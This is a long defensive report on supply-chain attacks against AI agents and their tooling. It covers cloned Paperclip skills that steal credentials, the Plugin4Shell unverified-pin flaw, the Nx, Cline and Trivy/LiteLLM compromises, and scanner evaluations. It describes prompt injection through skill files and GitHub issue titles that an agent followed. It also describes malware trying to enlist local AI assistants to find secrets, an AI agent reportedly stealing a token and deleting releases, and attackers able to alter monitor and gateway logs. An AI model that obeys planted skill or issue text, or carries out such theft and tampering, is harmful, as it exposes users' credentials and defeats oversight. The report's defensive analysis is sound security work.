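A skill is mainly a text document that explains how to do a task. The agent keeps a short description of each installed skill and loads the whole document into the text that the model reads when the description seems to fit the current task. The document can include instructions to open files, run commands or send messages, and some skills also include scripts for the agent to run.

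Suppose the bookkeeper installs a skill for preparing invoice summaries, and a later version adds an instruction to also send each summary to an archive address. An antivirus program would not flag the instruction because it is ordinary English. The instruction is harmless if the company owns the archive, but if a stranger owns it, following the instruction gives the stranger the company's invoice data. Koc and colleagues therefore argue that judging a skill requires knowing its stated purpose and the access it will have, as well as its contents.

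The usual defences against prompt injection are also poorly suited to skills. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions it finds in an invoice, but people install a skill so that the agent will follow it. Red Hat (2026) describes malicious skill text as prompt injection from a source the user already trusts. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, notes that such a skill can act through the accounts the agent is already logged in to, so the attacker doesn't need a software flaw.

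Agents often follow harmful skills. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) describes a study in which Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 malicious skill files on two coding agents. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time on Qwen Code.

### Cloned skills on skills.sh

In August 2026, the security company Zenity reported that an attacker had used this kind of trust to steal credentials. The attacker copied the skills that come with Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and offered the copies on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the timeline from archived pages and the attacker's change history.

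On July 2, the attacker registered a web domain and a GitHub organisation with names close to Paperclip's. Copies of Paperclip's skills appeared on skills.sh by July 5 and were still identical to the real ones. On July 11, the attacker added a setup guide with instructions to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched more than 100 file locations for login keys, cloud credentials and similar secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker. The altered skills were on the registry's trending list that day.

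The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. They referred the agent to the setup guide, which it was supposed to open only when someone needed to install or start Paperclip. A reviewer who read only the main files would have missed the harmful part.

Zenity noticed the skills late on August 1 and reported them. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours. By then the altered versions had been available for about three weeks.

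The same attacker was much less successful on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, where two packages with similar credential-stealing code appeared in July. An Amazon scanner and an outside researcher caught the first in under two hours, and the same researcher caught the second within an hour. Package registries have had years to attract people who watch every new release. Skill registries are newer, and the attack in the skills took the form of setup instructions.

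Zenity (2026) found dozens of other malicious skills in public registries. More than 30% of the dangerous ones used Claude Code or OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to download malware. One skill had been installed more than 250,000 times and had gone undetected for several months.

### What the 1.7 million installs count

By August 2, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip copies. That figure is the total for all the skills in the family, so one person who installed six skills would be counted six times. Zenity says it doesn't know how many people were affected.

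The install counts of individual skills give a rough idea of how much the 1.7 million total overstates the number of separate installations. Several counts were near 300,000. Zenity counted six skills in the family on July 11, and 1.7 million divided by six is about 283,000, which would be consistent with people installing the skills as a set. If they did, the set was installed closer to 300,000 times than 1.7 million, and even that figure includes repeat installs and automated systems. One skill already had 2,264 installs on July 5, when the copy was three days old, so automated installs may have been common from the start.

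Installing a skill did not necessarily lead to theft, either. Some people installed the skills before July 11, while the text was still clean. The setup guide put later users at risk only if their agent opened and followed it, although the attacker added other triggers to the copied Paperclip software. Zenity therefore advises treating a machine as compromised if the attacker's program ran on it, and investigating the other cases. Anyone who cannot rule out that the program ran should replace their credentials.

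The counter also leaves out any exposure through other sites and repositories that may have copied the instructions. The public record doesn't show whether the number of victims is small or very large.

### Plugin4Shell: pins that nobody checked

Pinning should prevent this kind of switch by keeping users on the version a reviewer approved. Many coding agents pin plugins, which are packages that can contain skills, connectors and scripts. The marketplace lists each plugin with a commit hash, a 40-character code that identifies one exact state of the plugin's files.

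*Plugin4Shell*, a disclosure from the security company AIR published on September 17, 2026, reports that four major coding agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's source repository could make the agent install different code, and the agent would still report the approved version. The attacker could be the original author, someone who had stolen the author's account, or a new owner. The substituted code would run with the user's access to files and internal systems. AIR calls the attack zero-click because it requires no action from the user.

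The fix is a short check. Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that the agent should compare the plugin it receives with the pinned version and stop if they differ. AIR reported the problem to all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compares AIR's account with the vendors' public pages as of September 27.

| Agent | Fixed version | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
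| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 2.1.179, released June 16 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on June 17, but the release notes do not mention it. |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 0.146.0 | OpenAI lists the new check in its public change log, and AIR verified the fix on August 12. |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | None as of late September | Digital Matters found no sign of a fix in the change log. GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to later changes in the repository. |
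| Gemini CLI (Google) | None planned | Google confirmed on August 4 that it is retiring the product and will not repair it. It had moved consumer users to a successor in June. |

As of September 18, none of the vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no entry in the public vulnerability catalogue. A company that relies on advisories and catalogue entries to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to hurry.

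AIR describes Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to accept because postmark-mcp came a year earlier. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says customers of both were unaffected. But its main technical point holds up, since two vendors changed their products in response. AIR is right that marketplaces cannot fully fix the flaw, because the agent has to make the comparison on the user's machine. A marketplace could reduce the risk by accepting plugins from fewer code hosts, but that would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI users.

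People can also check plugins without waiting for the agent's vendor. samy-blog describes Seal, a scheme that stores a fingerprint of each plugin's files in the user's project and checks the files against it before the agent loads anything. The agent has to support the scheme, and a matching fingerprint shows only that the files are unchanged.

### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

Pinning therefore depends on the quality of the review, which is mostly automated at a large registry. Koc and colleagues studied automated review at ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, so they were partly assessing their own tools. They used a snapshot from May 31, 2026, of the latest version of nearly every public skill.

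ClawHub uses three kinds of scanner. VirusTotal passes bundled files to about 70 antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses. A static analyser searches code and text for risky patterns, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses fixed rules and a language model to assess what a skill's instructions would allow an agent to do.

An automated reviewer called ClawScan then gives each skill a final verdict. It uses a language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, to weigh the scanner results alongside the skill's origin and moderation history. It rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. A "suspicious" rating means somebody should look at the skill before trusting it.

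| Scanner | All 67,453 skills | 206 rated malicious | 25,504 rated suspicious | 41,743 rated clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 flagged (7.7%) | 150 (72.8%) | 3,228 (12.7%) | 1,847 (4.4%) |
| Static analysis | 4,434 flagged (6.6%) | 26 (12.6%) | 3,053 (12.0%) | 1,355 (3.2%) |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 flagged (48.7%) | 14 (6.8%) | 19,209 (75.3%) | 13,633 (32.7%) |

The scanners seldom agreed. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and just 468 were flagged by all three. For any two scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged. Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and found values from 0.045 to 0.082.

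Some of this disagreement comes from how often each scanner flags skills. SkillSpector flagged nearly half the registry, including 26,527 of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged. It also flagged 3,511 (79%) of the 4,434 skills that the static analyser flagged. The overlap for that pair is only 10.4% because it is the 3,511 shared skills divided by the 33,779 that either scanner flagged. Even if SkillSpector had flagged all 4,434, the overlap would have been only 13.5%.

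VirusTotal and the static analyser make a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. Both flagged the same 586 skills, compared with about 343 expected by chance if their flags were unrelated. So these two tools detect different things, and the study's main conclusion holds.

If a marketplace relied on a single scanner, the threats it missed would depend on which scanner it chose. Measured against ClawScan's verdicts, SkillSpector alone would have let through 192 of the 206 malicious skills and held up 13,633 clean ones. VirusTotal alone would have missed 56 of the malicious skills and most of the suspicious ones. Blocking every skill with any flag would have stopped 156 of the malicious skills, but also 15,273 clean ones. No scanner flagged the other 50, which ClawScan classified as malicious based on evidence such as their origin.

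These figures do not measure accuracy. The verdicts come from a language model that was given the scanners' results, and the published data contain no human ratings to compare them with. "Malicious" also includes tools that break the registry's rules, such as a browsing skill that openly promoted getting past bot detection. SkillSpector's warnings often concern access that a user may reasonably accept. For example, a skill that copies meeting notes to local files got the highest risk score, 100, but the model judged it clean because it was open about what it did.

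### Review when the content can change

The ClawHub snapshot contains one version of each skill, so it cannot show how often skills change after review. These changes matter because even a perfect review on July 5 would have correctly passed the Paperclip copies, and users would still have received the altered text six days later.

A marketplace can deal with changes made after review by reviewing every new version and keeping users pinned to the old one until the review is finished. In the Paperclip case, a second review could have caught the change, because the new setup guide pointed to an outside download and static analysers already look for untrusted installation sources. This approach works only if the agent verifies the pin, which four major products did not do until this summer at the earliest.

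Review is much weaker when a skill fetches material while it runs. Pinning the Paperclip setup guide would have kept its wording from changing, but the attacker could still have changed the program on the server at any time. Snyk treats skills that fetch outside content as a separate class of risk for this reason. Red Hat points to the same gap in plugins that include a connector, whose operator can change what the connector returns without changing the plugin.

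Zenity's free service, AI Total, runs a skill instead of just reading it. A live agent uses the skill in a sandbox stocked with fake credentials, and the service records which files the agent opens and which servers it contacts. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that the service also advertises Zenity's business. Koc and colleagues, who have no stake in the service, also consider such tests the most accurate signal of risk, though expensive to run on a whole registry. Even a good test shows only what the outside server sent that day, so the marketplace would have to keep repeating it or require skills to include everything they run.

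The marketplaces have responded mainly with more automation and quick removals. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware*, OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that there were too many submissions for them to review. By the time of the snapshot, ClawHub was scanning skills before listing them. Koc and colleagues, writing partly on the registry's behalf, argue for several layers of checks and showing users the evidence behind each verdict. They also propose that ClawHub sign approved skills, which it did not yet do. An agent that checked the signature could then detect whether someone had altered a skill after approval.

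Vercel and GitHub acted quickly once Zenity contacted them, but a delisted skill stays on users' machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that anyone who installed one of the altered skills has to delete it by hand.

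## Package installers on developers' machines: Nx and Cline

The Paperclip attack usually depended on an agent following a setup guide. A software package can do similar damage without anyone reading it, because the installer may run the package's code during installation.

### What happens during an installation

Suppose the bookkeeper asks a coding agent for a small program that reads PDF invoices. The agent finds a suitable package and uses npm's installer to fetch it. The installer looks up the name in the registry and picks a version, normally the newest. It does the same for every package this one depends on and copies them all to the computer. Until July 2026, it then ran any install scripts they contained.

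An install script is a short program that finishes setting up a package, for instance by compiling part of it for the user's type of computer. GitHub's *Defending against dependency supply chain attacks* warns that these scripts run with the same permissions as the user's account, so they can reach files, login keys and cloud credentials. The installer downloads and runs the script in a single step, so the script runs even if nobody starts the new program, and an agent that calls the installer has no chance to inspect it first.

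*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports measurements by the security company Bloom Security across dozens of organisations. Agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Adebayo also gives a rate of two to three packages a day for developer machines, or at most 90 a month. The figures agree if the daily rate is per agent, since a developer's machine may run five or more agents.

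At 350 installations a month, a developer who approved each one would answer about 12 prompts a day, which gives people a reason to put the installer on an allowlist. Allowlisting the installer approves every package in the registry and every later version, so anyone who can publish a package the agent uses can run code on the machine.

### Nx: four hours in August 2025

Nx is a tool for building and testing large software projects, with about 6 million installs a week. *S1ngularity*, the project's post-mortem by Strumpflohner, explains how an attacker stole the token (a kind of password for programs) that Nx used to publish on npm.

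Nx had an automated workflow that checked the titles of code changes proposed by outsiders. A flaw in it let an outsider write a title that the workflow ran as a command, with broad access to the project's repository. The access was broad partly because GitHub had restricted default workflow permissions only for new repositories in February 2023, leaving existing ones unchanged. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that the flaw appeared on August 21 and that a researcher pointed it out publicly the same day. Nx tried to undo the change that introduced it on August 22, but outsiders could still reach the faulty version, and the attacker took the token two days later.

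The first malicious release appeared at 22:32 UTC on August 26. According to StepSecurity's timeline, a user warned the Nx team about two hours later, and the last malicious versions came out a few minutes after that. In all, the attacker published 19 malicious versions of eight packages. They stayed on npm for four hours, until npm removed them and revoked Nx's tokens.

Each of them had an install script that searched the computer for secrets. CNCF TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* lists GitHub and npm tokens, private login keys, cryptocurrency wallet files and the settings of AI tools as its targets. The script posted what it found in a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account, in an encoding that anyone could undo. More than 1,400 such repositories appeared.

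Nx's 6 million weekly installs average about 143,000 every four hours, so the number of repositories equals roughly 1% of normal installs over that period. Many of those installs were presumably of older versions or on automated build machines. The script also needed GitHub's command-line program to upload anything, so the number of repositories probably leaves out machines where the script collected secrets but could not upload them.

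Some developers ran the malicious version without choosing to install anything. isotope13's *Nx Build "s1ngularity" Supply Chain Attack* notes that several versions of Nx Console, the project's extension for a popular code editor, automatically ran the newest release of Nx. Nx has since added a check that the release came from its own build system.

The malware also tried to use AI assistants already on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini, to help find sensitive files. Assistants are useful for this because their owners have usually logged in and let them read files. Strumpflohner writes only that the malware "attempted" this and does not say how many assistants complied or refused. Refusals may depend on the wording of the request, as they did in the GuardFall tests. They would have made the search less thorough, but the script also collected secrets without an assistant.

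### Cline: a wrong token deleted

In the Nx attack, AI assistants were on the victims' machines, whereas attackers probably got into Cline, which makes one of the agents in the GuardFall survey, through an AI agent that the company used. Cline began using it on December 21, 2025, to sort its GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that people file there. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and that the agent, which ran on Claude, would analyse it with permission to run shell commands. An outsider could therefore put a prompt injection in an issue's title.

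The agent could do little more than read the repository and write on issues. But its workflow shared a cache, a store of files kept to speed up later runs, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test releases. Someone who controlled the agent could plant files in the cache and get code to run in the nightly workflow, which held the publishing credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it privately on January 1, 2026. He followed up three times and got no substantive answer. His account, *Clinejection*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction every time in tests on a copy of the repository. He published it on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

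Cline then began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token stayed active, although npm's management page for the organisation showed no active tokens. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced everything and that users did not need to act.

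At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The official advisory, OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), records only one change, an added install script that put OpenClaw on the user's machine. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. It also revoked the right token. Its code editor extensions were not affected.

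The token was probably stolen through an issue opened on January 28 with an instruction planted in its title. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, a forensic analysis, traces the break-in to that issue, and Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly workflow from January 31 to February 3, which fits. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the agent. If the forensic date is right, the attacker got in almost four weeks after Khan reported the flaw privately and twelve days before he published, so a prompt response from Cline would have closed the route in time.

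*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. Cline's program normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in an average eight hours, so this looks like ordinary traffic from people and build systems that received the bad version because it was the newest. As with postmark-mcp, the number of downloads doesn't show how many people were affected. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared.

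Cline says that nobody delivered malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the advisory rates the severity as low. Likhith disagrees because OpenClaw has broad access to the computer and can keep running in the background after the user removes Cline. The low rating fits the recorded damage, although installing a powerful agent without the owner's consent is still harmful. But the rating understates the danger, because whoever held the token could have published credential-stealing malware instead.

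### The Trusted Publishing flaw of October 2026

Both projects responded by adopting trusted publishing, which npm had introduced in July 2025. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed proof of identity, and npm exchanges it for a credential that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent token for an attacker to steal.

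Maintainers who adopt trusted publishing still have to revoke their old tokens. According to Likhith, Cline's earlier releases had come through trusted publishing, but npm still accepted the stolen token.

Bloom found another weakness in the system. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains that npm identified the approved repository by its name, although GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, an outsider could sometimes register the old name and gain the right to publish the package. This was possible only if nobody had yet published the package from the named repository, because the first release tied the permission to the permanent number. The flaw resembles that of the allowlist that recorded only the name `send_email`.

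Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. It reported the problem on June 6, 2026, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it on June 9 and announced the fix on October 2. A new publishing permission now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first successful release still ties the permission to the repository's permanent identity.

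These packages were exposed, meaning an outsider could have taken them over. Bloom carried out the attack only on a package of its own, and its researcher Golan Myers says it is unknown whether anyone used the flaw against others. Bloom also says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. That shows agents do use such packages, but it isn't evidence that anyone had tampered with this one.

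Attackers have also used other routes to compromise packages through trusted publishing. In May 2026, attackers stole a short-lived credential from the running release workflow of TanStack, a set of JavaScript tools, and used it to publish 84 malicious packages (SLSA, 2026). BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes a June 1 attack in which someone used a maintainer's compromised account to publish more than 30 Red Hat packages containing a credential-stealing worm. In both cases the packages had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The record correctly named the project's own build system, which the attackers had misused.

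### Which defences would have worked

| Defence | Nx | Cline | Repository-name flaw, if someone had used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at least a day before installing a new release | Would have prevented the theft | Would have prevented the installation of OpenClaw | Would have helped if somebody spotted the bad release in time |
| Turn off install scripts | Would have stopped the script that stole the data | Would have stopped the only change in the release | Would have stopped an install script, but not harmful code elsewhere in the package |
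| Use a lockfile | Would have protected projects that did not update in those four hours | Would have done little for people installing the program directly | Would have protected existing projects until their next update |
| Publish with short-lived credentials only | Would have left no lasting token to steal | Would have worked once Cline revoked the old token | Would not have helped, because the flaw was in this system |
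| Separate build accounts | Could have kept outsiders' proposals away from the publishing token | Would have kept a nightly credential from publishing the main program | Would not have helped, because the attacker would publish from a repository of their own |

A waiting period is the simplest of these. pnpm, an alternative installer, has enforced a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, according to the technology blogger Robert. In July, GitHub (2026) added a three-day wait to Dependabot, its service for proposing updates, but exempted security fixes. Either wait would have outlasted the Nx and Cline releases, but not the malicious version of postmark-mcp, which went unreported for eight days.

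Someone still has to examine the release during the wait. StepSecurity's automated scanner did that for Cline without needing any victims, but a user reported the Nx compromise, which might have taken longer to discover if everyone had waited. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes a debate in which one commenter called waiting the "lowest tech solution" he had seen in a long while. Another replied that a delay keeps working when attackers disguise their code better, and gives scanners time to catch up. The second argument seems stronger, given how quickly scanners have flagged many of these releases.

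Turning off install scripts would have stopped both attacks as they were carried out. pnpm turned them off by default in January 2025, and npm did the same with version 12 in July 2026 (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). Developers can still allow particular scripts, since some packages need them to work. In its guidance, GitHub calls disabling install scripts the most effective defence, but it protects only during installation. An attacker can put the same code in the package's main program and wait for the developer or the agent to run it. A coding agent may also try to allow a blocked script to fix a failing build, so only a person should have permission to do that.

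A lockfile pins every package in a project to an exact version, including packages the developer has never heard of, and usually records a fingerprint of each package's contents. It protects less well against a bad release of a tool that people install directly, such as Cline's program, or of an extension that always fetches the newest release. A lockfile can also give false assurance. Cline's nightly workflow reused cached files if their label matched the project's lockfile, but an attacker who could write to the cache could give planted files the right label.

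Short-lived credentials would have removed the tokens that attackers stole from Nx and Cline. They don't help much if the attacker controls the release workflow while it runs, as the TanStack case showed. Nx therefore added a manual approval with a second login factor for every release. Since May 2026, GitHub has offered all npm users a similar feature, staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it separately. An attacker who hijacks the workflow then can't release anything alone, but maintainers have to opt in, and InfoQ finds uneven adoption. The OpenJS Foundation still considers it most secure for many projects to publish from a maintainer's own computer with strong two-factor login, although this is slower for large teams.

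The bad releases of Nx and Cline lacked the signed provenance record that earlier releases had, but npm still let people install them. An installer that refused any release missing the provenance its earlier versions had would have stopped both, though it would have accepted the TanStack and Red Hat packages.

Nx and Cline both let outsiders reach their publishing credentials through an automated task that anyone could trigger. Separate build accounts address this mistake. Khan recommended that Cline publish its nightly versions as a different package with its own credentials, and keep shared caches out of any workflow that can publish. In June 2026, GitHub made the cache read-only for workflows that outsiders can trigger. Khan also advised removing shell access from the agent that sorted issues, since it had to do little more than read files and reply.

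## A compromised security scanner and model gateway: Trivy and LiteLLM

In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP stole credentials through Trivy, a program that companies run to check their software for security flaws. One of those credentials belonged to the makers of LiteLLM, a model gateway, and the group used it to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM five days after the attack on Trivy began. Both programs are monitors, and many users had installed them to make their systems safer.

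### What the two programs do

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software components against lists of known flaws and reports any matches. ARMO (2026) calls it the most widely used open-source scanner of its kind in cloud computing, with more than 100 million downloads from one registry alone. Companies usually run it in a build pipeline, the series of automated steps that tests, packages and publishes their software. Trivy has to read everything it scans, and in many pipelines it can also read the credentials that other steps use, such as cloud keys and publishing tokens.

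LiteLLM gives applications a single way to call models from many providers. If the bookkeeper's company used it as a gateway, the invoice agent would send every request through LiteLLM, including the text of the invoices, and get every answer back through it. LiteLLM would check whether the agent may use the model, log the call, and forward it with one of the company's model keys. Developers also build LiteLLM into other programs, including several agent frameworks such as OpenHands from the GuardFall survey, so people can have it on their machines without having chosen it.

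### The altered releases of Trivy

In late February, an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project and stole a privileged access token. ARMO attributes the theft to an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw, which also deleted all 178 of the project's releases. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) agrees and says TeamPCP came later, while Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* blames TeamPCP for both attacks.

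Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at once. According to the official advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the replacement took a few days, and the attacker may have used a still-valid token during that time to copy the new credentials. Aqua confirms that some credentials remained valid and that the attacker kept access through them.

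TeamPCP used that access on March 19. Many pipelines request Trivy's GitHub add-ons by a version label, and anyone with enough access to the project can point an existing label at different code. The attackers redirected 76 of the 77 labels of trivy-action, which runs a scan, and all seven labels of setup-trivy, which installs the scanner. A company that had used the same label for years would still have received the attackers' code. TeamPCP also published a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4.

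| Component | Available to users (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | March 19, 18:22 to 21:42 | About 3 hours |
| setup-trivy | March 19, 17:43 to 21:44 | About 4 hours |
| trivy-action | March 19, 17:43, to March 20, 05:40 | About 12 hours |
| Trivy container images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | March 22, 15:43, to March 23, 01:40 | About 10 hours |

Aqua Security says in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that its team identified and contained the attack at about 20:38 on March 19. According to the times in the advisory, however, users could still get the altered trivy-action for another nine hours. The March 22 container images came from another break-in, in which the attackers used separately stolen credentials. The attackers also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public that day.

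The malicious code searched each machine for cloud keys, login keys and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. The real scan also ran, so users saw the results they expected.

One of the stolen keys belonged to the European Commission, which had received a malicious version of Trivy through its normal updates. According to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, the attackers took the key on March 19 and used it to copy about 91.7 GB of compressed data from the cloud account behind the Commission's public websites. The data included names, email addresses and some email content, and may concern at least 29 other EU bodies. Another criminal group published the data on March 28.

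### Two malicious versions of LiteLLM

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, name three mistakes that let the attackers exploit this check. All the steps in the build pipeline shared one environment, that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, and the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version, so it accepted a compromised one. The scanner could therefore read the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, which it did not need.

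The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on March 24 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Initial evidence in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggested that they had bypassed the project's pipeline and uploaded both directly to PyPI. Both versions collected credentials, including keys to model accounts. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway's server program. Version 1.82.8 also ran the code whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

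A bug in the second version exposed the attack by making the malware start new copies of itself until the machine froze. This happened to an engineer at FutureSearch, an AI company, whose Cursor editor had started a connector that depended on LiteLLM. According to FutureSearch's timeline, the connector pulled in the malicious version at 10:58, six minutes after its release. The engineer investigated the frozen laptop with Claude Code, found the malware and reported it to PyPI. Trend Micro describes similar crashes on companies' live systems. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, cited by InfoQ (2026), thinks the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug.

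The attackers also interfered with the public warning about the malware. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that someone using the project owner's account closed the GitHub discussion of the malware, and that hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam.

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which fits the other evidence better. PyPI says the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at about 11:58. Integrity360 (2026) says FutureSearch made its discovery at 11:48, after a 40-minute window would have closed.

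The download figures also support PyPI's account, which puts downloads of the malicious versions at more than 119,000. At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 downloads, even if every install had fetched a malicious version. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives a lower count of 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, but that window would also have closed before 11:48. As with the earlier packages, none of these counts measures how many people were affected.

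LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00. The developers replaced their credentials, hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and paused releases until March 30. Companies that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image used pinned versions. But FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on LiteLLM, or 88%, lacked this protection and would have accepted a malicious version.

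### CloudSEK's estimate of the exposure

In August, the security company CloudSEK (2026) published a searchable list of organisations that the campaign may have exposed. CloudSEK now puts the total at more than 2,500. SOCRadar examined the individual records and found 2,188 organisations. It attributes the difference to how many records identify their owner. "More than 2,100" is therefore the safer figure.

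CloudSEK started with about 434,000 files that the attackers had taken from build systems. It says it obtained the files from confidential sources. According to The Hacker News (2026), CloudSEK matched them to organisations by looking for signs of ownership in each file, mainly the machine's identity and the email domains of the people who had changed the code. It then worked out the owner again from the logs and withheld the record if the two results disagreed. A match could get the top confidence rating only if the organisation's own domain appeared. SOCRadar reports that 56% of the records had this rating.

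The rating measures confidence about whose file it is. It doesn't show that the file contained a credential or that anyone used a stolen one. Volkswagen's entry lists 2,242 pipeline runs and no secrets. Another organisation's entry lists 3,459 secrets from six files, which may come from a few long dumps of settings. CloudSEK warns against reading the list as a count of victims, although its report describes the 434,000 files as 434,000 "pipelines potentially exposed".

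CloudSEK also sells monitoring for AI systems, and it would not say whether any of the organisations disputed their inclusion. SOCRadar's analysis used the same records, so it does not independently confirm the list. For comparison, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group's attacks compromised more than 1,000 organisations. Australian police had charged two men that week.

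SOCRadar found that the dates in the records point to Trivy, although CloudSEK's report attributes the exposure mainly to the LiteLLM compromise. The first record is from 18:05 on March 19, 22 minutes after the attackers began changing Trivy's labels. Of the 2,188 organisations, 2,085 (95%) appear before March 24, the day of the LiteLLM releases, so at most 103 first appear that day. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* later added a note to this effect but kept its headline. The data may understate LiteLLM's part, since the files came from build systems and many people installed LiteLLM on laptops.

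### What a compromised monitor can do

An attacker who controls a monitor can copy whatever it has access to and change what it reports. The public record from March documents the copying much better than any changes to reports.

| Effect | Trivy | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of credentials | Documented by Aqua and CERT-EU | Documented in the code of both versions |
| Further break-ins with stolen credentials | Documented at the European Commission, the security company Checkmarx and LiteLLM | The AI company Mercor reported unauthorised activity after installing a malicious version. |
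| Theft of the material under inspection | Possible, since the scanner reads a company's software | Possible, since the gateway handles every prompt and answer |
| False reports | Possible, but Aqua found that the real scan still ran | Possible, but no public account describes altered logs |

Trivy's scan results may well have been correct. A company that received a clean report on March 19 probably had software without known flaws, but the attackers had also just stolen its cloud keys, and the report would not have shown the theft. Because the attackers could change the scanner's code, they could also have made it leave out a flaw. A company that used a malicious version therefore has to repeat its scans with an uncompromised one, even if it has no sign that the results were wrong.

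A malicious gateway would be worse for an organisation that oversees AI agents, because the gateway's log may be its main record of the agents' prompts and the models' responses. The malicious code in version 1.82.7 was in the program that handles this traffic, so the attackers were well placed to read prompts or remove log entries. The published analyses describe only credential theft, but an investigator could not rely on an affected gateway's logs to prove that nothing else happened.

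A monitor can also reach the wrong conclusion because the material it reads misleads it, even if nobody has touched its code.

### Keeping monitors independent

Two monitors are independent if an attacker who controls one gains nothing that helps against the other. The European Commission's security centre had monitoring that was independent of Trivy, and noticed the break-in through alerts about unusual network traffic and unusual use of the Commission's Amazon account. But the alerts came on March 24, five days after the theft of the key, and did not prevent the loss of the data. Such alerts also help only if staff act on them, and people at OpenAI missed some in another incident.

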